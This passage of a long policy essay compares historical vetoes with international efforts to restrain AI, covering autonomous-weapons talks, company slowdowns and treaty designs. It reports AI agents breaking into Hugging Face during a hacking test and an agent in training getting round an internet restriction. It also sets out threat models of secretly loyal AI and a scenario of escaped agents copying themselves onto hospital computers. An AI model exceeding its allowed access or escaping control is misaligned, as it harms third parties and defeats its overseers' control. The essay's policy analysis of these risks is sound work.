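Published veto totals differ, partly because some lists count each rejected amendment or membership application separately. By the end of 2025, the Soviet Union and Russia had cast between 120 and 160 vetoes, the United States about 90, the United Kingdom about 30, and China and France about 20 or fewer each. The United Kingdom and France have not cast one since 1989.

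On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, eleven members of the UN Security Council voted for a resolution deploring the attack and demanding that Russia withdraw. China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed it. The veto spared Russia condemnation by the UN's most powerful body, but the Council was very unlikely to send an army against a nuclear power anyway.

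Two days later the Council referred the matter to the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote and nobody has a veto. The referral was a procedural decision, so Russia's vote against it did not count as a veto. This route dates from 1950, when the Council recommended military help for South Korea while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings, and the Soviet delegate then returned and blocked further action. In a resolution called "Uniting for Peace", the Assembly claimed the right to recommend collective measures, including force, whenever a veto stopped the Council from responding to a threat to peace.

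In March 2022 the UN General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions, but it could only recommend action, and Russia kept fighting. Turning to the Assembly had worked much better in 1956, after Britain and France vetoed a Security Council resolution on the Suez crisis. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force, and Britain and France withdrew, though American financial pressure on Britain probably did more than the vote to bring that about.

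A permanent member's veto on the UN Security Council is much harder to buy than a Polish deputy's was. Permanent members do use their vetoes to protect smaller allies, as Russia did for Syria and the United States for Israel. Elected members' votes are cheaper. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that a country's American aid rose by 59 per cent when it joined the Council.

Defenders of the veto say it keeps the great powers inside the organisation and stops the other members from voting for a war against one of them. The Soviet Union and the US Senate would probably both have rejected a UN without it in 1945. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, normally required unanimity but did not count the votes of parties to a dispute, so Japan could not stop the League from condemning its seizure of Manchuria, and it left in 1933. No permanent member has left the UN, and none has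 fought a full-scale war against another since the Korean War, when Chinese troops fought American troops serving under the UN flag while Taiwan's government held China's seat.

Nuclear weapons may well explain most of that peace. The defence is also too narrow to justify every veto. It justifies vetoing a decision to use force against a permanent member or its vital interests, but not, for instance, the vetoes with which the Soviet Union kept countries out of the UN in the 1940s and 1950s. The five permanent members could give up such vetoes without much risk of war. But amending the UN Charter requires ratification by all five, so any one of them can block reform of the veto, as any one deputy could in Poland after 1768.

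### Four ways round a veto

| Way round | Example | Protection it gives up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting on some matters | The Commission's plan for sanctions | Members must carry out decisions they voted against | Everyone must first agree to the change |
| A willing subgroup | The 24 states liable for the Ukraine loan | Outsiders lose influence over the others, who bear the whole cost | The outsiders' conduct may defeat the purpose |
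| Emergency powers | The Article 122 freeze | Parliamentary scrutiny and time to object | Members can stretch the definition of an emergency |
| Another body | The Constitution of 1787, "Uniting for Peace" | The promise that rules change only with every member's consent | The new body may lack the power to act |

Letting the willing members act as a subgroup takes the least from the dissenter, who keeps his money and his freedom to refuse. This would not have worked for the American import duty, because if twelve states had charged it without Rhode Island, merchants could have landed goods there and carried them untaxed across the border. Exemptions also encourage other members to seek their own. The Irish Times' *Viktor Orbán may be gone, but Europe's Ukraine funding headache remains* (2026) reports that by November 2026 an "awkward squad" of populist prime ministers wanted to opt out of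 a €45 billion EU loan for Ukraine. Each country that opts out increases the share borne by the rest.

Majority voting on listed subjects spreads losses more evenly among members and lets them know in advance where they can be outvoted. The difficulty is deciding which measures fall under those subjects. The Article 122 case shows how a majority can reclassify an asset freeze from foreign policy to economic policy when it needs to. Courts can police this, but usually only after the decision has taken effect.

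Emergency powers are the quickest to use, as the Polish nobles found with confederations, but using them becomes a habit. Kreilinger counts five regulations under Article 122 in the twelve years before 2022, then six in 2022 and 2023. A fixed expiry date would limit this danger, but unless a majority could renew the measure, a dissenter could again demand concessions in return for renewing it.

Setting up another body is the most drastic choice. Consensus talks, which are still used for autonomous weapons, failed to ban landmines in the 1990s, so governments that wanted a ban negotiated their own treaty. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The new American government of 1789 did better because it had a kind of leverage over Rhode Island that the General Assembly lacked over Russia. Rhode Island needed trade with the other twelve states far more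 than they needed Rhode Island.

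## Who can block a joint response to AI dangers today

Any one of 128 governments can block international rules on autonomous weapons, because the Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Nobody has a legal right to veto a coordinated slowdown in AI development, which company leaders discussed openly in 2026, but several companies and governments could ruin it by continuing their own work.

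### The autonomous weapons talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts landmines and blinding lasers. Many members want it to also cover autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In December 2021 its review conference could not agree to open negotiations, and Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed the major military powers. In November 2023 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure, so a three-day meeting lost more than a day, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. A United Nations document shows that the members then agreed to have a group of experts draw up the elements of an agreement by consensus, and to leave open for now whether it should be binding.

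By 2025 even routine business had become difficult. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, reports that the members' meeting that year lasted 31 minutes, and that the meeting's president told delegates his nomination depended on the shortened format.

On the morning of 4 September 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported doubts that the experts would agree on anything. They adopted their final report that day. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours of the last day revising the text behind closed doors, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. They removed requirements that autonomous weapons behave predictably and reliably, and that a human review any AI-selected target before an attack.

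According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the report also no longer mentions ethical considerations, how these weapons are designed and developed, or the ability to trace how a system reached its decision. It still says that obeying international law requires human control and judgement. The other governments could not have refused the cuts without losing the whole report.

By then 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. Seventy of them were members of the convention, and 65 is a majority of 128.

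### The November conference

The next review conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked its agenda before noon. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The dispute also kept the conference from reviewing how members were carrying out the existing convention. The opposition in the Sejm of 1720 also obstructed proceedings by refusing to elect a marshal.

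The governments wanted very different things. The table relies on The Straits Times, the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), and two summaries of the Guardian's reporting, Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* and The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*.

| Government | Position in late 2026 |
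|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Start negotiating rules now |
| Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | A political agreement without the force of a treaty |
| United States | Five years of work on a non-binding agreement |
| Russia | No new limits, because existing humanitarian law is enough |
| China | Abstained on negotiations in October, then appeared open to a new protocol |

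The talks ran past their Friday deadline and ended early on Saturday morning. Around 100 countries had backed binding rules on a short timetable, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The conference instead gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an agreement by consensus. The experts will also recommend whether the agreement should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

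The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. The experts may now draft an agreement, whereas the previous mandate only let them list what one might contain. But any member can still block any clause in 2028, including the one that would make the agreement binding.

It is hard to tell how many governments would have used their vetoes, because when one member openly refuses, others who share its view can stay polite and let it take the blame. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. But the United States also opposed a binding treaty, so if Russia had given way, the Americans might have had to block the treaty themselves.

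Calhoun's argument relied on the fear of a stoppage. Russia had little of that fear, because a failure to agree left it free to develop whatever weapons it liked.

The convention's members have sometimes reached agreement under the consensus rule. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, before such weapons were in general use. The major powers accepted that ban, presumably because they did not much want the weapon. The members last restricted a particular weapon in 1996, but they also adopted a protocol in 2003 on explosives left behind after wars, so the claim repeated by Antena 3 that the convention has produced no new arms law for 30 years is not quite right.

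### Votes and declarations that anyone can join

Supporters of a treaty have turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October 2026 its committee on disarmament voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

Such votes measure opinion, which was already heavily in favour. Resolutions on the subject won 164 votes in the same committee in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025, so three years of campaigning have not added any support. The states that matter most are still opposed, and the resolutions are not binding.

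The 163 states could negotiate a treaty among themselves. Stop Killer Robots has urged states to begin with whoever is willing, and Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes regional groups in Latin America and Africa that have called for regulation. Governments banned cluster munitions this way in 2008, through a separate treaty. Russia, Ukraine and the United States did not join it, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war.

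Each protocol to the weapons convention binds only the members that accept it, so a majority could never have imposed a treaty on Russia or the United States. Their vetoes did, however, stop the other members from writing a treaty in this forum. Supporters of a treaty have accepted this for years because one without the main military powers would not cover many of the weapons that worry them.

A declaration on military AI in early 2026 had much the same result as in Geneva, even though any government could sign it and none could stop the others from signing. China, Israel, Russia and the United States all refused to sign it, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. According to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*, the American and Chinese refusals made other countries hesitate too. It quotes the Dutch defence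 minister, Ruben Brekelmans, who said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", a situation in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated.

### Proposals for a slowdown

In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy. The old version had promised to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's article *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that under the new version the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

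Under Anthropic's old promise, no other company could stop it from pausing. Now a close competitor can do so by staying close, even if it does not know about the policy. If every frontier developer (a company building the most capable systems) adopted the same condition, any of them could keep its nearest rivals from pausing. The old promise was not very secure either, since Anthropic could withdraw it without asking anyone.

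In July 2026 a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* discussed a coordinated slowdown. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with three proposals. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate worldwide. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Anthropic committed only to the first proposal, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted "Dario is right". Three days later, according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

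Anthropic and OpenAI could each carry out the first proposal without anyone else's consent. The second requires rivals to agree, and may also require the government's permission, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. The third depends above all on the United States and China.

President Trump opposed a slowdown. Axios reported that by mid-September he had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and CBS News later quoted him as saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with no legal force on internal controls and outside auditors. On 25 September the US government had announced a channel to China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the subject. Antena 3 adds that, according to the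 Americans, Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed human control of autonomous weapons in November. These contacts could eventually lead to limits, but neither government has accepted any so far.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British institute Chatham House, argues that neither the United States nor China can currently accept an enforceable agreement. The United States is home to most of the leading companies and can regulate them itself, so it sees no reason to bind itself by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods.

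### What a company can do alone

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless each stopped some of their own work in 2026 without waiting for anyone else. In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, the company then paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

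OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models wherever they used tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model planned for October because of results in its own safety tests.

These pauses suggest that some dangers can be reduced before every developer agrees to act. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so OpenAI could reduce that danger by itself. A pause also gives a company time to repair its safeguards and lets other companies see that they could survive stopping for a few weeks.

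However, a company has strong reasons of its own to stop a system that is breaking into other firms' computers, since it may face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. It has much less reason to stop when the danger falls mainly on other people or comes from the industry's combined progress. The pauses with a known length lasted only weeks, and outsiders had to rely mostly on the companies' statements about what the pauses covered.

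OpenAI's rivals did not stop. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a test model on 21 August, according to Bloomberg, while OpenAI's largest run was still on hold. Google announced its new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within a week of OpenAI's wider pause, 9to5Google reported. A pause of a few weeks probably does a leading company little harm. After a year's pause, the company might no longer be among the leaders, and its caution would then have little influence on the most capable systems.

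### When carrying on amounts to a veto

A deputy who called out "I do not allow" stopped the rest of the Sejm from doing what it had agreed to do. An AI developer that refuses to stop work does not have this power, because the others can still stop. But it could still defeat their agreement if they achieve too little without it.

Suppose five developers are racing and would each lose 5 in business by stopping. If all five race, each expects to suffer harm of 10. The table uses these invented numbers to compare two kinds of danger. In the first, each developer that races adds 2 to the harm everyone suffers. In the second, everyone suffers the full harm of 10 as long as even one developer races. Each figure in the table is a developer's gain compared with everyone racing.

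| Developers that stop | Harm adds up: one that stops | Harm adds up: one that races | One is enough: one that stops | One is enough: one that races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +2 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +4 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | +6 | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | +3 | +8 | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | +5 | none left | +5 | none left |

When each developer that races adds to the harm, no single developer has a veto. Any three of the five could sign an agreement and each gain 1, so it would take three refusals to prevent every worthwhile deal. The difficulty is getting the signatories to keep their word. If four have stopped, the fifth gains 8 by racing but only 5 by stopping too. This is Brekelmans's prisoner's dilemma, in which even a developer that fully believes in the danger is tempted to race.

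When one racing developer is enough to cause all the harm, any developer can defeat the agreement alone, which makes the comparison with the liberum veto fairly close. But each developer has less temptation to do so. Once the other four have stopped, the fifth gains 5 by joining them and nothing by racing, so an agreement could hold if all five trusted one another. It would fail if one developer doubted the others or did not take the danger seriously. A developer that expected harm of only 4 would keep racing, because it would lose 5 by stopping, and the other four would have prevented no harm by stopping.

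A partial agreement could reduce AI-enabled fraud and hacking, which probably grow with the number of capable systems in use. It may not prevent someone from building a system nobody can control, because one determined developer may be enough. People who disagree about which danger is more serious will also disagree about whether a partial slowdown is worth having.

Both cases need a different remedy from the one the Polish reformers wanted. Majority rule could have cured the liberum veto because a law passed by a majority of the Sejm would have bound the minority too. An agreement among AI developers to slow down could take effect with three or four signatures, but it would not bind developers that had not signed.

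The hold-out's bargaining power also differs. A Polish deputy could sell his consent because a law could not pass without it. A developer can ask for payment only if the others' restraint depends on its own, as Anthropic's policy now allows. If the others will stop anyway, it can benefit from their restraint without stopping itself.

### More developers, more parties to win over

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. The restraint he has in mind would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power. Governments would gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict some research, and check on one another.

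He thinks such a regime could begin with an agreement between the United States and China, because they lead in AI development and could each bring in their allies. Coordination becomes harder if more countries develop advanced AI, since there are "more individual actors to appease", or if fewer countries side clearly with either power.

The claim is plausible, though *The Closing Window* makes it in a few sentences and does not try to measure the effect. A possible objection comes from Tsebelis, who argues that a new veto player does not make agreement harder if its position lies between those of existing veto players. If so, a country with views between the American and Chinese positions should not be an obstacle.

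But this reasoning applies when one decision binds everyone. In the cases in the first half of the table, a developer can want a slowdown as much as the others do and still prefer to race while they hold back. So even a sixth developer with moderate opinions would be one more party the rest had to watch, pay or threaten. A country that only uses AI systems built elsewhere would not add this problem, and Barnett recommends selling small buyers access to large data centres rather than the chips themselves.

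The number of parties able to block a joint response can grow over time even if no government shares its technology. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. In two years, training it in the same time would take about 11,000 chips at the slow end of that range and about 28 at the fast end. If it took 11,000, those able to train it would still be governments and big companies, which inspectors could find. Twenty-eight chips would fit in an ordinary office, and inspectors could not realistically find every office that had them.

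*The Closing Window* also rates how easily each development could be undone. It considers a government's refusal of inspections reversible, the geopolitical changes difficult to reverse, and progress in training methods almost impossible to reverse. If that is right, today's political objections may matter less than the training methods that spread in the meantime, because researchers will still know those methods after a new president drops his predecessor's objection.

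### Whether a crisis would break the deadlock

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree before something goes badly wrong. International bodies cannot enforce rules on powerful states, and regulators have far less money and expertise than AI companies. Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, while one estimate put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion for 2026. Governments also disagree about basic facts, so it is hard to prove that anyone has broken an agreement.

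A crisis, they argue, can "weaken vetoes" by making inaction look worse than cooperation. Officials or experts temporarily gain authority and can bypass the usual objectors, provided that others accept their right to decide. Their examples include the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which led to international agreements on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to stricter rules for banks. The veto-player model predicts something similar, because policy changes once an emergency has changed the most reluctant player's mind.

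The examples need some caution, since people remember the crises that led to new institutions better than those that led to nothing. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises do not reliably produce good rules, and they treat the disjointed response to Covid-19 as a warning. Central banks and nuclear regulators also existed before the disasters that strengthened them, so somebody was ready to act. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft agreements and give safety institutes emergency powers before a crisis.

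Their paper appeared in March 2026, and incidents in the following months provided a small test. The attack on Hugging Face and the later incidents at OpenAI led to pauses, Amodei's proposals, the voluntary accord and the new channel between Washington and Beijing, but no government accepted a binding limit on developing advanced AI. A worse accident might lead to more, but it would do serious harm, and if the system at fault could not be switched off, agreement might come too late to help.

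### Too many vetoes, or nobody with authority

One way to separate the two problems is to ask what majority voting would have changed.

| Joint response | Who can legally block it | What majority voting would change | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Any of 128 governments | Negotiations on binding rules could begin | Russian and American acceptance |
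| Declaration on military AI | Nobody | Nothing | The main military powers' signatures |
| Agreement between companies to slow down | No company, though antitrust law may | Nothing | Inspection and penalties |
| Agreement between the US and China | Each government, for itself | Nothing, since neither can outvote the other | A way to check compliance that both accept |

Only the autonomous weapons treaty clearly faces too many vetoes. Majority voting would have given its supporters the mandate they wanted in November 2026, though it would not have made Russia or the United States obey the result. The main obstacle to the other efforts is that nobody can bind those who refuse.

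Within each country, by contrast, the government can make law for its own companies. A federal law could hold every American developer to the same limit, so Anthropic would no longer need to worry that OpenAI was using a pause to catch up. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, according to Reuters. But Trump opposes such a law and could veto it, which would block the only authority that could bind most of the leading companies at once. Wilkinson and colleagues note that he has also tried to stop individual states from regulating AI, which would remove another way to regulate it without his agreement.

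Such a law would not bind Chinese developers, and there is no authority above the two governments that could. Barnett points out that rivals have agreed to restrain themselves without one before. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites despite their deep mistrust, so each could make its own restraint depend on what its inspectors found. Missiles and their launchers are large enough for inspectors to count, but a copy of an AI model fits on a disk, and Barnett concedes that nobody yet knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

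## What proposals to disperse control over AI would do in an emergency

Many proposals for governing AI give more people a say, to try to stop a small group from using it to seize power. In an emergency, those people might have to agree within hours. Whether that is a problem depends on which decisions need their consent and what happens if they withhold it.

### The case for dispersal

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the best-known case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Anyone who wanted to take over a country used to need help from soldiers, police and officials, some of whom might refuse. The report describes three ways advanced AI could remove this check. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could build systems that pass every security test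 but are secretly loyal to them. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that surpasses any human at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking.

They want developers to share their best systems with several parties and check those systems for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. In an earlier essay, *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson on balance opposed merging the leading Western AI projects into one. They expected a merger to concentrate power, and were unsure whether it would slow the race with China or keep secrets safer.

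Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* defends a milder kind of dispersal, in which many existing bodies each control the use of AI in their own field. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use an unsafe tool, an insurer could charge those practices more, and a hospital could refuse to buy the tool. The essay draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems run by their users. In those that lasted, several bodies usually watched for rule-breaking, so the failure of one mattered less. A refusal also does limited damage, because doctors can reject a tool without stopping engineers from using it.

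In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue for binding vetoes over the military use of AI research. At present, they say, researchers, universities, funders and buyers can all blame one another, and a university that refuses military money loses it to a less scrupulous one. In their toy model, with its default numbers, a chain of six actors can enforce only about 13 per cent of the responsibility it shares, and competing institutions settle at a restraint of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model assumes, rather than demonstrates, that a veto raises enforcement to 100 per cent. Responsibility also weakens in the model as more actors share it, which is a reason to give one body clear authority instead of giving a little to everyone.

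### The case that dispersal weakens coordination

Barnett and Scher argued in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), before *The Closing Window* did, that a pause is harder to arrange when there are more developers. They ask how far the technology could spread before a worldwide halt became impossible, but don't answer the question.

In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht is sympathetic to proposals that would give individuals more control over AI, but he sees two political problems. First, governments would lose the ability to intervene in how people develop and use AI, and would find it nearly impossible to regain that ability. He compares this with the US government's mostly unsuccessful attempts to regain control over the internet from ICANN, the body that manages its domain names. Second, a rival country might keep its own AI centralised and pull ahead in military uses. He thinks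 supporters of decentralisation need a specific answer to this.

The Cosmos Institute essay criticises some kinds of dispersal too. It doubts that local communities could run AI by voluntary agreement, since they lack the money, skills and legal authority to maintain shared computers or settle disputes. A well-organised minority could also take over, because public design meetings often attract activists and professionals rather than a fair sample of those affected. The essay leaves limits on dangerous capabilities to governments. But like Ostrom on climate change, it warns against waiting for a worldwide agreement before acting.

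A reader commenting below the essay raises a further problem with expert vetoes. Ostrom's fishermen wanted to preserve the fishery, but taxi drivers asked to judge self-driving cars might call them unsafe in order to keep their jobs.

These writers are partly discussing different powers. Davidson and colleagues would share capable systems so that more people could act, while Sahoo and colleagues would give more people the power to stop.

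### Who would decide

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes spreading ownership of AI companies by letting investors from all over the world buy shares. The companies would develop AI under the laws of their host country. He hopes that foreigners who shared in the profits would have less reason to race the companies or sabotage them.

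Bostrom's model relies largely on ordinary company law, so it would disperse ownership but leave daily control with managers, who could start or stop a system without asking the shareholders. Shareholders normally choose the directors by majority vote, so a worried shareholder could not stop anything alone. Someone could gain control by buying enough shares, or keep it through shares with extra votes, and the host government could overrule the foreign owners. Bostrom accepts that his model does little about an AI system that tries to take over by itself, and he thinks other governance models share this gap.

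In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give much more detailed voting rules. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as does Barnett, and want to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it is safe. Their draft treaty sets up an Executive Council, which at first would have only two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any new decision; otherwise nothing would change. A technical body would do the daily work, and either government could veto its decisions.

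The treaty would ban the largest training runs. Medium-sized ones could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved them in writing. If a run produced worrying abilities, the technical body could order a pause and decide when it was safe to resume. The body's Director-General could also change the size limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

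So starting a run takes two consents, while stopping one takes a single order that neither government vetoes. The articles on the council and on training leave open whether a pause stays in force while a government objects. If it doesn't, the country hosting a dangerous run could cancel the pause at once. The council also appoints the Director-General, so either government could keep the post empty, and nobody could then use its emergency powers.

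The "off switch" that Barnett and Scher describe is less specific. Governments would put in place the laws, institutions and equipment needed to halt dangerous AI worldwide before deciding whether to use them. Barnett and Scher suggest that the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of countries could control the switch.

It would matter enormously who held the switch. An American president might act within an hour, though Barnett and Scher ask whether the president has the legal power even at home. In the Security Council, any permanent member could block a halt. If the Council ordered one without an end date, any permanent member could also block lifting it. Barnett and Scher leave open who should hold the switch, who would give the orders, how many false alarms to accept and how to stop someone from seizing the switch.

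Under Sahoo and colleagues' plan, universities, funders and others could set up veto committees without a new treaty. The committees could block the use or transfer of research, but not the research itself or its publication. Agreed grounds for a veto would include military use, surveillance of marginalised groups and breaches of international law. Representatives of affected communities would have as much voting power as the technical experts.

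In the main text, Sahoo and colleagues promise collective decisions and a right of appeal, but they don't say how many votes a veto needs, how long an appeal may take, or whether a project stays blocked during the appeal. They also want communities to be able to block projects by objecting. If any one community could do so alone, the rule would resemble the liberum veto. They acknowledge that hostile actors might capture a committee.

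Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI promised to adopt in September 2026. These evaluators could have a lot of information but very little power. Unless the company agrees to more, they can only warn it, and perhaps the public, that something is wrong. A company that chooses its evaluators can avoid troublesome ones. If the government chose them instead, it might appoint its allies, especially if it feared that the company was disloyal.

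| Proposal | Who must agree to start or continue | Who can stop | Who can restart | If nobody agrees | Who might capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's shareholder model | Managers, within the law | Managers, directors or the host government | Managers, unless the government forbids it | The company carries on | A large shareholder, a founder or the host government |
| Treaty of Scher and colleagues | Both governments' inspectors, for medium-sized training | The technical body, subject to either government's veto | The technical body, subject to the same veto | New medium-sized runs do not start | Either government |
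| Off switch of Barnett and Scher | Nobody, until someone uses the switch | Left open | Left open | Development continues | Whoever holds the switch |
| Veto committees of Sahoo and colleagues | Whoever runs the project, unless the committee objects | The committee, by a vote of unstated size | An appeal body, by unstated rules | The project presumably goes ahead | An organised group or hostile outsider |
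| Embedded evaluators | The company | The company, unless it gives them more power | The company | The company carries on | The company or a government |

### A system that must stop within hours

Suppose an AI company's agents escape from a test early one Sunday morning and start taking over hospital computers, copying themselves to new machines every hour.

Under Bostrom's model, a manager could shut down the company's own machines immediately. If the managers hesitated, perhaps because they feared the effect on the share price, the directors or the government would have to step in. An embedded evaluator could alert both, and an evaluator with the power to stop the system could do so before they replied.

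A veto committee would probably meet too late, and its agreed grounds, such as the sale of a system to an army, might not cover an accident. The treaty lets the technical body pause training, but these agents are already trained and running. Scher and colleagues focus on training because they want to prevent such systems from existing, and they say that controlling systems already in use would require more invasive measures. Barnett and Scher, however, want their off switch to cover systems in use.

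In this kind of emergency, it helps if many people can each stop a system. Suppose five people hold this power, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being awake, reachable and convinced within the hour. The chance that they stop the system is 99 per cent if any one of them can act alone, but 8 per cent if all five must agree.

Even if the company decided quickly, copies would remain on the hospitals' computers. The hospitals, some of which might be in other countries, would have to disconnect those computers, and the company could not force them to.

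### A defence that must start

Suppose criminals are using AI to attack power stations in several countries and are finding security flaws faster than engineers can fix them. A developer has a system that could repair the flaws but has not finished testing it.

If the same five people must all approve its use, the chance that they will do so within the hour is again only 8 per cent, and this time a refusal keeps the power off. They may still be right to refuse, because an untested system with access to power stations could make things worse. But any rule based on the assumption that doing nothing is safe will lead to the wrong decision if the attack is doing more damage than the defence would.

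Under Bostrom's model, the company could offer its system at once, and the power companies could decide whether to take the risk. Having several developers makes it more likely that someone has a usable defence ready. If four developers each have an independent, even chance of having one, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one does. But the criminals may also have stolen their system from one of those developers.

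The treaty would allow people to go on using existing AI, so some defences would need no new permission. But if a defence required a medium-sized training run, inspectors from both governments would have to approve it. If the attack mainly hurt one country, the other could demand something in return for its consent, whether that was China or the United States. The Director-General might get round a refusal by temporarily raising the size above which a run needs approval, since Scher and colleagues do not require urgent changes to make the rules stricter. But then no other run of that size would need approval either, for up to 30 days.

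The veto committees could obstruct the defence of power stations that supplied military bases, because someone might object that defending them was a military use. Sahoo and colleagues also want their system to protect peaceful research, but a right to refuse harmful projects doesn't provide a quick way to approve useful ones.

Scher and colleagues would reply that attacks like this are a reason to keep dangerous AI from being built. They expect some forms of attack, perhaps including biological weapons, to remain much cheaper than any defence. Even where defenders can eventually win, attackers may have the advantage at first. This is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't help the engineers once the criminals have the system.

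### A rival that breaks the agreement

In the third emergency, the United States and China have both accepted the treaty, and American intelligence finds signs of a secret training run in China. (The problem would be the same if the countries were reversed.)

The council approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites, and its decisions require consensus, so China could block an inspection of its own site. The United States would still have other ways to respond. The treaty has separate articles on disputes and protective action, and each government would keep watching the other with its own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues expect enforcement to begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and allow for stronger action to disrupt a dangerous project. But a veto would move the dispute outside the council, where it could escalate.

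The League of Nations did not count the votes of the parties to a dispute. In a council of two, that rule would leave nobody to vote, and excluding only the accused member's vote would let the accuser decide alone. Neutral members could judge between them, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small because fewer members can change the rules more quickly.

The honest government must also decide whether to resume its own training. If it may do so as soon as it suspects cheating, a mistaken report could end the agreement, but if it has to wait for proof, it may fall behind. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building such a system themselves. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, so a long investigation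 could use up much of the American lead.

Embedded evaluators would be more useful here than in the attack on the power stations if they could report to people outside the company. Each company could then learn whether its rival was keeping its word. Under Bostrom's model, investors with shares in both companies would gain less from one beating the other, though they might not know about a secret run.

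The veto committees would have the least effect. A committee at one university cannot stop another university from accepting work the committee refused. Sahoo and colleagues set out to solve this problem, but their proposal works only if enough funders and institutions adopt the same rules, which again requires coordination.

### Rules that might work in all three

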